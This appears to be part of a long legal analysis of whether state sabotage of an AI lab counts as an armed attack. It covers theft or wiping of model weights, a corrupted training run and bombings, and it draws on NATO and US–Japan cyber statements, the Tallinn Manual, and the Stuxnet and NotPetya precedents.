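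The defused bomb is a hard case because it had no effects. The rule in Graham covers force that was "liable to cause" casualties, such as a missile that misses and falls harmlessly into the sea, but a strict reading of "scale and effects" would exclude the bomb. Few governments would want to start a war over a bomb that never went off, though they might well use it to justify consultations under Article 4.

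In the original version of the covert explosion, almost any lawyer who accepts that a state sent the bombers should conclude that the deaths and damage together amount to an armed attack. This would be true even if the bombers had expected the building to be empty, because they set off the bomb on purpose, and unplanned deaths do not make the attack an accident.

The missile strike is even easier to classify. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists the bombardment of another state's territory, and the attacker admits to the strike. Lawyers could disagree only about the attacker's excuse that it had to stop a dangerous AI project.

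### Could the saboteur claim self-defence?

If the rival's claim of self-defence were valid, the victim's allies could not lawfully respond with force, because a state cannot use self-defence against lawful self-defence. The rival would have to show that it faced an armed attack, or at least an imminent one, and that only force could stop it.

The classic statement of these requirements followed an incident in 1837, when British forces from Canada destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying Canadian rebels. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster insisted that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 1986, the International Court of Justice expressed no view on whether a state may act before an attack occurs.

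According to Graham, a state may shoot down a missile already in the air. Some governments also support acting earlier, when an attack is imminent. Germany rejects strikes before an attack has begun, whereas France accepts them in exceptional cases if the attack is imminent and certain. But even governments with a broad view of imminence agree that some threats are too remote to justify force. The manual rules out force against a state merely because it may one day have both the means and the wish to attack.

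An AI project in training falls into that last group because its government has not decided to attack anyone. After Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981, the United States said that another state's military capacity "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force", as quoted by Just Security. It has also argued before the International Court of Justice that possessing nuclear weapons is not in itself an unlawful threat. By that reasoning, a half-trained AI model, which is a much less concrete danger, would hardly justify an attack.

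The rival's best reply builds on the fear behind MAIM, that superintelligence might cancel out its nuclear deterrent. If the rival waited for proof of hostile plans, it could be too late to defend itself. Some governments accept part of this reasoning. Under the "last window of opportunity" test, a state may act when it is about to lose its last chance to defend itself, even if the attack would not come immediately. The United States adopted this test well over a decade ago, according to Articles of War's *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense*.

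The reply also has a precedent from 1946. That year a group of American advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote that atomic weapons had changed the meaning of "armed attack", which they thought should include some of the steps that come before dropping a bomb. Graham records that later that year the UN's Atomic Energy Commission suggested that a serious breach of atomic controls might give rise to a right of self-defence.

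These arguments leave out the attacker's commitment to attack. The last-window test, in the form that most of the Tallinn Manual's experts accepted, applies only when the attacker is "clearly committed to launching an armed attack". Schmitt reports that some of the experts would have allowed a state to act before its enemy had the necessary weapons, but only if the enemy had already decided to use them. A rival that bombs a London lab because of what Britain or the United States might do with the lab's model cannot show that either country has decided to attack. The 1946 proposals depended on states first agreeing to atomic controls, so that breaking them would itself be a sign of hostile intent, but no comparable agreement limits the training of AI models.

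The rival would also have trouble showing that it had no alternative. In the oil platforms case, the International Court of Justice called the necessity requirement "strict and objective", so a government's sincere fear is not enough. The court noted that the United States had complained repeatedly to Iran about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that attacking them was unnecessary. A state that bombed a lab without first protesting, negotiating or asking for inspections would face the same objection. It would also have to explain what the strike could achieve if the company could resume training elsewhere.

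Recent practice has made the law less settled. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The US legal defence of the 2026 war with Iran cited Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons, but also attacks by Iranian proxies and missile strikes on Israel in 2024, The Jerusalem Post reported. The State Department's legal adviser also argued that the fighting could count as part of an armed conflict already under way, according to Opinio Juris' *Never-ending War* (2026). A state that attacked an allied AI lab in peacetime would have no such history to cite. But the law on force depends partly on what states do and accept. The International Court of Justice said in 1986 that a claim to a new right might help change the law if other states shared it. If governments came to tolerate strikes on weapons programmes, an attack on an AI project would become easier to defend.

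A state that carries out covert sabotage would also struggle to claim self-defence. Article 51 requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council, and in the Nicaragua case the Court counted the United States' failure to do so against it. The government behind the covert explosion cannot report it without admitting responsibility. If that government claimed self-defence only after investigators exposed it a year later, few states would believe the claim.

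## What NATO, the United States and Japan have said about cyberattacks

NATO's leaders have said since 2014 that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, and American and Japanese ministers said much the same about their own treaty in 2019. Neither alliance has said how much harm a cyberattack would have to do to qualify. NATO leaves this threshold unstated deliberately, as two secretaries general have explained publicly.

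### From Wales to Vilnius

NATO leaders first mentioned cyberattacks in a summit declaration in 2002, according to Prucková's *Cyber attacks and Article 5*, a short history from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. They first connected cyberattacks with Article 5 at the Wales summit in 2014, when they declared that a cyberattack could harm a modern society as much as a conventional attack. The North Atlantic Council would decide "on a case-by-case basis" when a cyberattack would lead to the invocation of Article 5. Prucková notes that this wording presupposes that a cyberattack could do so and addresses the question of when.

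At the 2016 Warsaw summit, NATO leaders made cyberspace a domain of military operations, alongside land, sea and air. They also said the Council could invoke Article 5 over a hybrid attack, NATO's term for hostile action that mixes military and non-military, open and covert means. This may matter more to an AI lab than the statement on cyberattacks, since a saboteur could use hackers, a bribed employee and a bomb in the same campaign. NATO's *Countering hybrid threats*, a guide last updated in January 2026, lists sabotage among the hybrid methods and gives the targeted country the main responsibility for responding. NATO can send specialist support teams if that country asks.

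For years NATO's leaders spoke of "a cyber attack" in the singular, and analysts mostly assumed that it would have to be as destructive as a bomb or a missile, according to Defense One's *When Does a ‘Cyber Attack’ Demand Retaliation?*. At Brussels in 2021, the leaders added that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. They repeated this in the 2022 Strategic Concept, NATO's main policy statement, and at the 2023 Vilnius summit. CEPA notes that at Vilnius they again left the decision to be made case by case. The Vilnius text says such activities "could reach the level of armed attack and could lead" the Council to invoke Article 5. Because of the second "could", the allies can agree that there has been an armed attack without making a joint declaration.

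In its November 2025 guide to Article 5, NATO says that "significant" cyberattacks and other hybrid attacks may count as armed attacks, and that the term is not limited to open military strikes by a state. Since 2014, the allies have widened the kinds of attack that might qualify, but they have not been any more precise about how much harm an attack must cause.

Prucková writes that NATO has acknowledged that attacks like those on Estonia in 2007 could lead the allies to invoke Article 5 today. Those attacks used floods of junk traffic to make the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries unavailable, on and off, for about three weeks, but destroyed nothing. If the allies would invoke Article 5 over that, it would be hard for them to argue that wiping a lab's weights and backups was too small an attack to qualify. But the Tallinn Manual's experts concluded that the 2007 attacks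 fell short of an armed attack. Those attacks also targeted much of a country's public life, whereas a lab's customers might be mostly businesses that could switch to a competitor within days.

### The Ankara declaration and the warnings of late 2026

In Ankara on 8 July 2026, NATO's leaders reaffirmed their "ironclad commitment" to Article 5 but did not repeat the sentence about cyberattacks. They mentioned hybrid threats only once, when describing the security environment.

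NATO has kept its cyber policy despite this omission. The Ankara declaration has six short paragraphs and leaves out most of NATO's standing policies. The leaders had also omitted the cyber sentence from their equally brief declaration at The Hague in 2025, and NATO restated the policy in its guide a few months later. Five days after Ankara, NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) called Russia's cyber activities a threat to the allies' security. But the omission slightly weakens the policy, which now rests on older declarations and on remarks by officials. A reluctant government could play these down more easily than a recent promise by its own leader.

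At a public event in the United States in September, an audience member asked Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, how Article 5 would apply to a hybrid attack. According to BlackSeaNews' *Рютте відмовився відповісти, чи буде активовано статтю 5 у разі гібридної атаки*, he replied that the article is deliberately ambiguous and that NATO will never tell anyone exactly when it applies, because that would help its adversaries. He added that the public never sees some of NATO's responses, and that others take a different form from the attack. He gave the example of Baltic Sentry, a mission to protect undersea infrastructure that NATO launched after a cable between Finland and Estonia was cut. In New York the next day, he repeated that NATO had a range of responses ready, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO says it is ready to counter Russian hybrid attacks* (2026).

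A senior NATO official, speaking anonymously in Brussels on 30 November, went a little further and warned that Russia's growing campaign of sabotage could lead the allies to invoke Article 5, according to 24 Канал's *Можуть задіяти статтю 5* (2026). BlackSeaNews' *Гібридні атаки РФ можуть призвести до застосування Статті 5 НАТО* gives more of the briefing. The official said the policy also covers cyberattacks and that the allies would decide what to do at the time. They might respond to a large cyberattack with sanctions, the expulsion of diplomats or a change in NATO's military presence.

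Allies can do all of this without invoking Article 5, and they might not agree to invoke it. Matthew Whitaker, the US ambassador to NATO, has said all 32 allies would have to consult on the question. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, has said he does not want his country drawn into a war because of "some Article 5", according to BlackSeaNews's report on Rutte's remarks. In September the allies were discussing how to respond to Russian sabotage and cyberattacks but had reached no consensus on using Article 5, according to UNN's *В НАТО заговорили о статье 5 из-за российских гибридных атак* (2026).

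### The US–Japan statement of 2019

The U.S.–Japan Security Consultative Committee, the alliance's senior committee, met in Washington on 19 April 2019. Its members were US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, Acting Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan, and Japan's foreign and defence ministers, Taro Kono and Takeshi Iwaya. Their *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee* (2019) affirmed that a cyberattack "could, in certain circumstances, constitute an armed attack" under Article V of the U.S.–Japan security treaty.

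Tokyo had reportedly been pressing for this commitment (Glosserman 2019, *2+2 Meeting Hits (Almost) All the Right Notes*). In 2015 a joint working group on cyber defence had agreed only that the two countries would consult and work together on serious incidents (National Security Archive), and in 2017 the ministers again offered only consultations. The 2019 statement gave Japan roughly the assurance that NATO's members had received in 2014. Michael Bosack, who had worked on the alliance at the headquarters of US forces in Japan, wrote in The Japan Times that the United States had never given such a guarantee in any other bilateral alliance.

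The words "could" and "in certain circumstances" commit neither government to a view of any particular attack. The ministers said they would decide case by case and through "close consultations", as they would for any other threat. On paper, therefore, cyberattacks face no extra requirement. The two governments would also consult after a missile strike on a data centre near Tokyo, though presumably only briefly.

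The ministers did not say what scale of cyberattack would count or how certain the allies would have to be about who was responsible. Bosack called their statement transformative but thought it would not mean much until the allies had settled both questions.

They did stress that each country was responsible for protecting its own networks and critical infrastructure, and Japan was poorly equipped for this in 2019. Glosserman put its military cyber defence team at 150 people, against an estimated 6,000 in the United States. He also doubted that Japanese law allowed the team to enter a foreign network to stop an attack. A Japanese law passed in May 2025 lets the police and the armed forces disable servers that hackers are using for serious attacks. In January 2023 the committee also said that attacks on satellites could lead the allies to invoke Article V.

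If hackers wiped a lab's weights from servers outside Tokyo, Japan could insist on discussing the attack under Article V. American officials could not easily argue that hacking is never covered, but they could still decide that this attack falls outside the treaty.

### America's other Pacific allies

In 2011 the United States and Australia agreed to consult if a cyberattack threatened the territorial integrity, political independence or security of either country. The National Security Archive treats this as a similar extension of the ANZUS treaty, but the promise is weaker than the one to Japan because its wording follows the ANZUS article on consultation, not the one on armed attacks. The threshold for invoking it is therefore low. The theft of a leading Australian lab's weights might well threaten the country's security, and Australia could then ask for talks without showing that anyone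 had used force.

In April 2023, the presidents of the United States and South Korea agreed that their alliance extends to cyberspace and that their governments would discuss how the two countries' defence treaty applies there. A week later, the United States and the Philippines issued defence guidelines recognising that threats could arise in cyberspace and take hybrid forms. However, their explicit promise to invoke their own treaty concerned armed attacks on ships, aircraft and armed forces, including in the South China Sea. That wording gives little basis for invoking the treaty if hackers steal a Philippine company's data.

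### What the statements change

These statements interpret the treaties but do not amend them. NATO's members would have to ratify an amendment, as they ratified the protocol that redrew the treaty area when Greece and Turkey joined. But under the law of treaties, a later agreement among all the parties about what a treaty means counts in interpreting it. NATO's leaders have repeatedly accepted that some cyberattacks can be armed attacks, so a member could no longer argue persuasively that hacking is by its nature outside Article 5.

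The rival state has not agreed to any of this, and the UN Charter protects it from force whatever NATO decides. If wiping a lab's weights is not an armed attack under Article 51 of the Charter, the allies cannot make it one by declaring that it is, and bombing the hackers' headquarters in response would still be illegal. But a position held by 32 governments may gradually influence how other states understand the Charter.

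The summit texts described here, NATO's guides to Article 5 and hybrid threats, and the 2019 US–Japan statement do not name AI labs as something the allies would defend. When AI comes up, it is usually as a tool or a danger. In Ankara, the leaders said NATO was "adopting powerful AI models". DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026) report in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* that the alliance is using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

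The omission does not exclude labs, because the allies have never published a list of eligible targets. They don't name hospitals or stock exchanges either. A government arguing that labs are covered could also find some support in broader statements. In Brussels in 2021, the leaders expressed concern about cyberattacks on "critical infrastructure and democratic institutions". In Rome in November 2026, Deputy Secretary General Radmila Shekerinska said that hybrid threats increasingly target whole societies and called for closer cooperation with the private sector, according to NATO (2026). But no ally has committed itself in advance, so the lab's government would have to persuade the others during the crisis that a lab is important enough.

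### Does vagueness deter or invite attacks?

Prucková quotes Jens Stoltenberg, Rutte's predecessor, as saying that both the trigger for Article 5 in cyberspace and the allies' response "must remain purposefully vague". The reasoning is that if NATO announced that it would act only after a cyberattack had killed ten people or done $1 billion of damage, a hostile state could safely do slightly less. A state that has to guess the threshold may stay well below it. Prucková thinks this uncertainty encourages restraint.

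Vagueness also helps the alliance's 32 governments agree. They can accept that some cyberattacks would qualify, but they would probably never agree on a numerical threshold. A government that publicly sets a threshold also loses credibility if an attack crosses it and the government doesn't respond.

Critics think an adversary will test limits that are unclear. Meer's *Is NATO's Article 5 sufficient in the age of hybrid threats?* calls the article's flexibility both a strength and the feature that hybrid threats are meant to exploit. Kumar et al. (2025) want clearer thresholds and better ways to identify attackers. According to The Express Tribune's *Cyberattack on NATO could trigger collective defence clause*, US Senator Mark Warner conceded soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 that ambiguity might still be the right choice. But he doubted that the West had made its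 red lines on cyberattacks clear enough to the Russians or to its own public.

More recent complaints are about the allies' conduct as much as their wording. Experts and diplomats quoted in Euronews' *NATO's deterrence 'weakened' by lack of response to Russian attacks* (2026) argue that Europe's weak reactions to Russian aggression are reducing NATO's ability to deter and encouraging the Kremlin to take more risks. A precise threshold would not fix this, because an adversary will find out if the allies are unwilling to act, and may find out sooner if they have published a threshold.

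The record fits both views. Prucková observed in 2022 that Russia had been a steady source of limited cyberattacks on NATO members but had avoided going further. NATO's vagueness may have discouraged larger attacks, but it did not stop the limited ones, and no one can show what Russia would have done if NATO had drawn a clear line.

How well ambiguity protects an AI lab depends largely on how much harm the attacker needs to do. A state that wanted to destroy a lab's weights and backups would run a serious risk, because it couldn't know how the allies would react. But a state that only wanted to copy the weights or spoil a training run could stay far below any plausible threshold for an allied response and still gain most of a year. Ambiguity does little to deter these quieter methods, and a published threshold would do even less, since it would confirm that they fall below it.

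The allies could, however, say that a destructive attack on an AI lab might lead them to invoke Article 5, without saying how destructive it would have to be. A saboteur would still have to guess the threshold, but could no longer hope that the allies would treat the attack as merely a company's security problem. But every large company would want the same assurance, and adversaries might conclude that they could safely attack industries the allies hadn't named.

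### When small attacks add up

Under the accumulation doctrine, a state may judge a series of linked attacks together, and they can amount to an armed attack even if none would alone. The International Court of Justice has considered incidents together but has never found that a series amounted to an armed attack. The Tallinn Manual accepts the doctrine for cyber operations if the same attacker, or attackers acting together, carried out related incidents that are serious enough when combined.

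NATO's 2021 reference to "cumulative" activities suggests that allies could count several small incidents together. Its press office told Defense One that NATO chose the word deliberately, because several small incidents caused by one attacker can do as much harm as a single destructive one. The press office denied that this lowered the threshold for Article 5, arguing in part that there was no clearly defined threshold to lower. That answer is accurate but unhelpful, because a campaign is more likely to reach even an unknown threshold if the allies count six incidents instead of one.

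Defense One names France and Britain as supporters of the doctrine, but the evidence for Britain is thinner. The French defence ministry says that cyberattacks that are each too small to be an armed attack may together qualify as one if their combined effects are serious enough. The British government, in the passage quoted, says only that a pattern of cyber activities might together be "an internationally wrongful act justifying a response". Many wrongful acts are far less serious than an armed attack, and the justified response might be a countermeasure. It is also unclear how the other members understood the word when they accepted it in 2021. Defense One also asks whether espionage and criminal ransomware count, and how close together the incidents must be.

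The main danger of the doctrine is that a government could collect old grievances and present them as one attack. The American legal case for the 2026 war with Iran went back to missile strikes on Israel in 2024. The usual safeguards are that the incidents must be connected and come from the same attacker, and that force must still be necessary.

A hypothetical campaign against the lab from the five test cases lasts a year and consists of six incidents. The same rival state is responsible for at least five of them.

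| Month | Incident | Harm | Would it count towards an armed attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Intruders copy the weights of one model | $500 million in expected sales | Probably not, because this is espionage |
| April | Tampered software burns out 900 chips | $30 million of equipment | Yes |
| June | Ransomware stops customer service for nine days, and a criminal gang takes the credit | $70 million in income | Only if the state was behind the gang, and even then disputed |
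| August | Hackers shut down part of the cooling system, and two technicians suffer burns | $110 million of equipment | Yes |
| October | Junk traffic keeps the service offline for five days | $50 million in income | Disputed, because nothing breaks |
| December | An agent burns down the backup generators | $25 million of equipment | Yes, as part of a hybrid campaign |

The lab's directors would add up all six incidents and report a loss of $785 million. A cautious allied lawyer would count only those in April, August and December, which caused $165 million in physical damage and two injuries. Under the International Court of Justice's test, those three would make a serious but disputed case. The August attack alone would probably meet the lower threshold in Graham's manual, so counting incidents together matters most to governments that set a high threshold.

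It would also help them show that force is still necessary, which is hard after a single act of sabotage. Three physical attacks in nine months suggest that a fourth is coming, so the allies would have stronger grounds for self-defence in December than after any of the incidents alone.

The lab might not realize that the incidents were part of a campaign. Chips fail for ordinary reasons, so its engineers could easily blame the April losses on a bad batch. The police would treat the ransomware as a crime, and a different team would investigate the fire. If the attacks hit labs in several countries, the allies would also have to decide whether they could combine the harm done to different states. Article 5 treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but it has no rule for counting three lesser attacks on three members as an armed attack on any of them.

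A careful saboteur would leave out the August attack. That would reduce the physical damage to $55 million, with nobody hurt, and few allies would call the remaining incidents an armed attack even if they counted them together. The lab would still have lost $675 million, more than nine-tenths of it in sales and income.

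## Whether lost data, lost money or lost time can amount to an armed attack

The theft of weights, the corrupted training run and the wiping of weights and backups all leave the lab's buildings and machines intact. Most governments that have published a view describe a cyber armed attack in terms of death, injury and physical damage, which would exclude all three. A few accept other kinds of severe harm, but their examples involve services that a whole country depends on. Of the three cases, only the wiping could realistically fit those exceptions.

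### What the Tallinn Manual's experts agreed on

Under Rule 13 of the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013), whether a cyber operation is an armed attack depends on its scale and effects, as in the Nicaragua case. The manual has 95 rules with commentary, based on the conclusions of a group of lawyers and practitioners who studied how existing law applies to cyber warfare. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), the NATO-accredited centre in Tallinn, brought the group together in 2009.

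The experts agreed unanimously that some cyber operations are grave enough to be armed attacks. Most thought "armed" did not require a weapon, as long as the effects resembled those of a conventional armed attack. The experts also agreed that any use of force that kills or injures people, or damages or destroys property, has sufficient scale and effects. They did not count spying or theft by computer, or brief or occasional interruptions of non-essential online services, as armed attacks.

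The experts would count every consequence of an operation that the attacker could reasonably have foreseen. If hackers tamper with a water purification plant, for example, the illness and deaths of people who drink the water count. Most of the experts also thought that the attacker's intention was irrelevant. Spies who accidentally wreck the computers they are searching might therefore commit an armed attack, although the victim would struggle to show that it needed to respond with force.

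The second edition, published in 2017, renumbered the armed-attack rule as Rule 71 but made no substantive change to the first edition's rules and commentary on force (Schmitt and Pakkam, *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, 2024). CCDCOE has since begun a third edition and asked outside experts for comments. Work was still under way in June 2025, when two lawyers contributed material on settling disputes peacefully (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual*, 2025). The third edition does not appear to have come out yet, so the armed-attack commentary in use is essentially that of 2013.

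### Where they disagreed

The experts disagreed about operations that do great harm without injuring anyone or physically damaging anything. Their standard example was a cyberattack that crashes a major international stock exchange. Some would not call this an armed attack because they did not think financial loss alone was the right kind of damage. Others thought the consequences would be catastrophic enough for it to qualify. They thought an attack that severely disrupted a country's critical infrastructure could also be an armed attack, even if it destroyed nothing.

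A lab's government would need to persuade its allies to accept this second view and to agree that the lab was important enough for it to apply. Losing one company's AI service would rarely do as much damage as a stock market crash, which can ruin pension funds and banks across a continent.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* applies the law to a hypothetical blackout in a country that belongs to a defensive alliance. A foreign intelligence service takes control of part of the power grid and leaves tens of thousands of households without electricity, many of them for days. Nobody is hurt and no equipment breaks. The analysis finds that this lack of destruction weighs strongly against calling the operation an armed attack. The country also discovers the cause only after the power is back, when force is no longer necessary to stop the operation. A government whose lab discovered a corrupted training run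 after six months would have the same problem, and its citizens would have suffered much less than people without electricity.

### Judging an operation that breaks nothing

The Tallinn Manual lists factors that governments are likely to consider when deciding whether a cyber operation is a use of force. Schmitt and Pakkam find that governments tend to judge whether an operation is an armed attack in the same general way, but more strictly. No government has objected to using several factors, though each tends to choose its own.

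Severity is the only factor that can decide on its own whether an operation is a use of force. In Schmitt's original account, as the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* summarises it, physical harm to people or property is enough. Harm to critical national interests also counts towards severity, so a lab's government could argue that an attack on the lab harmed those interests.

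| Factor | Corrupted training run | Wiping of weights and backups |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Expensive, with no physical harm | Expensive and long-lasting; worse if vital services use the models |
| Immediacy: how soon the effects appear | Over several months | Overnight |
| Directness: how closely the act leads to the harm | Open to dispute, because training runs also fail by themselves | Very closely |
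| Invasiveness: how far the attackers penetrated a secure system | Deeply, with an employee's help | Deeply |
| Measurability: how precisely the victim can count the harm | Partly, because nobody knows how good the model would have been | Precisely, in files, days offline and repair costs |
| Military character | Weak, unless the lab works for the armed forces | The same |
| State involvement | Strong, if the victim can prove it | The same |
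| Presumptive legality: whether it resembles conduct the law allows | No, because the intruders did more than spy | No, for the same reason |

The wiping looks more like a use of force than the corrupted run does, mainly because the harm is sudden, obvious and easy to count. This favours a patient saboteur, because governments would be slower to condemn an operation that worked gradually and resembled bad luck, even if it caused the same eight-month delay.

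### What governments have said

Many NATO allies would consider severe economic or other non-physical harm when deciding whether there had been a use of force, but fewer have said that such harm could be an armed attack. By early 2026, 17 of NATO's 32 members had published their own positions on how international law applies to cyber operations, according to a survey by CCDCOE researchers Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports that ten more were covered only by a joint EU declaration, and that Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published nothing.

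The statements below come mainly from CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, which collects the governments' own texts. The last column shows how each position would apply if someone wiped a lab's model weights and backups.

| Government | Harm that could make a cyber operation an armed attack | Would the wiping qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Substantial loss of life, or considerable physical or economic damage | Only if the disruption spread far beyond the lab |
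| Norway (2021) | Severe damage to critical infrastructure or state functions, or disabling them | Only if the country depended on the lab's models |
| Italy (2021) | Significant physical damage, injury and death, or disruption of critical infrastructure | The same |
| Singapore (2021) | Death, injury or physical damage; in limited circumstances, a long outage of critical infrastructure | The same |
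| Ireland (2023) | In exceptional cases, loss of computer function comparable to a conventional armed attack | Possible in principle, but a high bar |
| Germany (2021) | Destruction, injury and death are relevant, as is the strategic context | Unlikely, but open to argument |
| Denmark (2023), Poland (2022), Switzerland (2021) | Death, injury or serious damage to property | Probably not |
| United States (2021) | Death, injury or significant destruction | Probably not |

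France's position is the most helpful to a lab because it explicitly mentions economic damage. But its example is a failure of critical infrastructure that might paralyse large parts of the country, cause technological or ecological disasters and claim many victims. France also says that a use of force may fall short of an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible. An attack on a lab that could restore its service from backups within a week would almost certainly not qualify.

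The Netherlands is more cautious about calling economic harm an armed attack than about calling it a use of force. It cites advice from 2011 that the ban on force traditionally covers armed force and not purely economic pressure, but adds that a cyber operation with a very serious financial or economic impact might still be a use of force. On armed attacks, it says only that there is no international consensus about operations that cause no deaths or destruction. Denmark can similarly imagine that an attack on the financial system would be a use of force, but its examples of armed attacks are plane crashes and serious physical damage at a power station. Finland has said that the collapse of a state's financial system "merits further consideration".

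The low American threshold for self-defence would help a lab whose transformer had burned down much more than one that had lost only files. The sabotage must still be a use of force, and the examples in American statements involve death, injury or significant destruction. Japan said in its 2021 statement that a cyber operation can be an armed attack, but the passage on self-defence gives no examples of the harm required.

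All EU members, including Ireland and Austria, approved the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024). Its discussion of the use of force recognises that a cyber operation can seriously disrupt daily life without physical damage. For an armed attack, however, the declaration requires scale and effects comparable to those of a conventional one. It lists deaths, injuries and damage to property, "including ICT infrastructure" (computers and networks), among the relevant factors. Slovenia's government accepts in its more recent position that a cyber operation with purely non-physical effects may be a use of force, but all its examples of armed attacks cause physical harm.

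The lab's lawyers might try to avoid the dispute by arguing that deleting every copy of a model destroys property, since a model has an owner and can be worth billions of dollars. On this argument, the deletion should be treated like physical destruction, which the Tallinn experts agreed can amount to an armed attack.

Governments disagree about whether data count as civilian "objects", which the law of armed conflict protects during a war. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes restrictive national interpretations, under which data are not objects, from expansive ones. Slovenia takes the restrictive view because it thinks an object must be visible and tangible. These rules decide what armies may attack once a war has begun, so neither view settles whether deleting data can amount to an armed attack. But a government that does not think data are objects in wartime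 would probably hesitate to treat deleted data as destroyed property in peacetime.

The argument would be stronger if the attackers had also corrupted the chips' built-in software so badly that the lab had to throw the chips away. The lab's government could then point to ruined equipment, which fits the EU's reference to ICT infrastructure. A small change in the attackers' method could therefore affect the legal result more than several extra months of delay.

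### Two precedents: Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most analysts believe the United States and Israel built it. A common estimate is that it disabled about 1,000 centrifuges.

Schmitt records that some of the Tallinn experts thought Stuxnet had reached the level of an armed attack, unless its makers could justify it as self-defence against an imminent attack. The others did not go that far, which is surprising because the experts had agreed that a use of force that damages property is enough to qualify as one.

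Like the corrupted training run, Stuxnet sabotaged a valuable project slowly and left the engineers looking for a fault in their own work, but it also broke machines. The experts who were willing to call it an armed attack relied on the damage to the centrifuges, and the commentary does not mention the delay to Iran's nuclear programme. Since the experts disagreed even about physical damage to a state nuclear programme, very few would call an operation that only spoils a company's software an armed attack.

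NotPetya provides a comparison for financial harm. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released this malicious program through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread to companies in many countries, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Maersk expected to lose up to $300 million and had to reinstall thousands of servers.

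No ally treated NotPetya as an armed attack. France wrote in 2019, after both Stuxnet and NotPetya, that no state had yet described a cyberattack against it as an armed attack. According to CCDCOE's *Use of force*, by 2022 no victim of a non-destructive operation against critical infrastructure had suggested that it was even a use of force, which is a lesser accusation.

Russia's main target was Ukraine, but that doesn't fully explain the allies' restraint. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that serious enough spillover into another country could be an armed attack on that country, even if the attacker had not intended it. Denmark or the United States could have made that argument but chose not to.

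The wiping of the lab's weights costs $3 billion, less than a third of NotPetya's total, so on money alone the precedent weighs against calling it an armed attack. But NotPetya's damage was spread across many companies and countries, and most of the companies were working again within weeks, while the wiping is a deliberate attack on one lab that needs fourteen months to recover. The allies' silence in 2017 is also not a legal ruling, since a government may have good political reasons not to call something an armed attack even when it could.

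### The theft of weights

Of the three cases, the theft causes the largest financial loss, but the argument for calling it an armed attack is the weakest. The lab still has the model, which it spent $1.5 billion training. The $4 billion is the value of sales it expects to lose once the rival can offer a similar product. That loss depends on how customers behave, what the rival charges and whether the lab releases something better in the meantime.

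The Tallinn experts agreed unanimously that cyber theft is not an armed attack, and they made no exception for very valuable files. They probably would not treat switching off a security system in order to spy as a use of force either. France's reference to economic damage is unlikely to support a claim of armed attack here, because its example is a country that can no longer function normally, whereas the lab's service never stops.

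The answer could change if the theft caused physical harm. For example, the program that copies the weights might overload a control system, causing the cooling to fail and starting a fire that kills two technicians. Most of the experts would judge the operation by the deaths and the fire, even though the intruders only intended to copy files.

### The corrupted training run

In the second case, the lab spent $900 million on computing time and got a model it cannot use. That loss supports a stronger claim than lost sales would, but the chips still work and the lab can train the model again. The eight-month delay is the more serious harm, but none of the national positions discussed above includes delay alone as a reason to call an operation an armed attack.

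A delay carries more legal weight when physical destruction causes it. If the saboteurs had caused the same eight-month delay by burning out $900 million worth of chips, the lab's government could claim extensive damage to property and would have a serious case under the stricter positions. The lab's researchers and investors might see little difference between the two operations.

The corruption would be more dangerous if it left a hidden fault in a model that still worked well enough to sell. Suppose hospitals later use the model to calculate drug doses, and the fault makes it recommend ten times the correct dose for certain patients. Deaths among those patients would be foreseeable, like the illnesses caused by contaminated water, so the original sabotage could amount to an armed attack.

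The victim might not have to wait for anyone to die before using force. The Tallinn experts thought that planting a logic bomb, hidden code that does damage when certain conditions occur, counts as an imminent armed attack if those conditions are likely to arise. In their view, code that only gives an attacker the ability to do damage later does not count unless the attacker has already decided to use it. A fault that will certainly affect hospital patients is closer to the logic bomb, but force would be unnecessary if the lab can prevent the harm by withdrawing the model.

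### The wiping of weights and backups

The third case comes closest to an armed attack. The attackers destroyed an existing model in one night, and the lab has no copy left. The loss may also be partly permanent. Training involves many random choices, so retraining will usually produce a model with similar abilities but different weights. If the attackers also deleted the training data and the records of earlier experiments, the lab might not be able to recover even similar abilities.

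The government, however, is concerned with how badly the wiping hurts the country. The $3 billion cost of recovery is 0.1 per cent of a year's output in an economy of about $3 trillion. Few people would call that economic damage on the scale of a war. The three months without service could matter more, depending on who uses the models.

If most of the lab's customers were marketing firms and software companies that lost money and switched to a competitor, even France and Norway would have little basis for calling the incident an armed attack. The government could argue that the attackers had disabled state functions and critical infrastructure if the tax office, the main ambulance service and two large banks all depended on the lab's models and needed a month to replace them. If ambulances arrived late and patients died, the government could also cite those deaths as foreseeable, and the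 disagreement about non-physical harm would matter much less.

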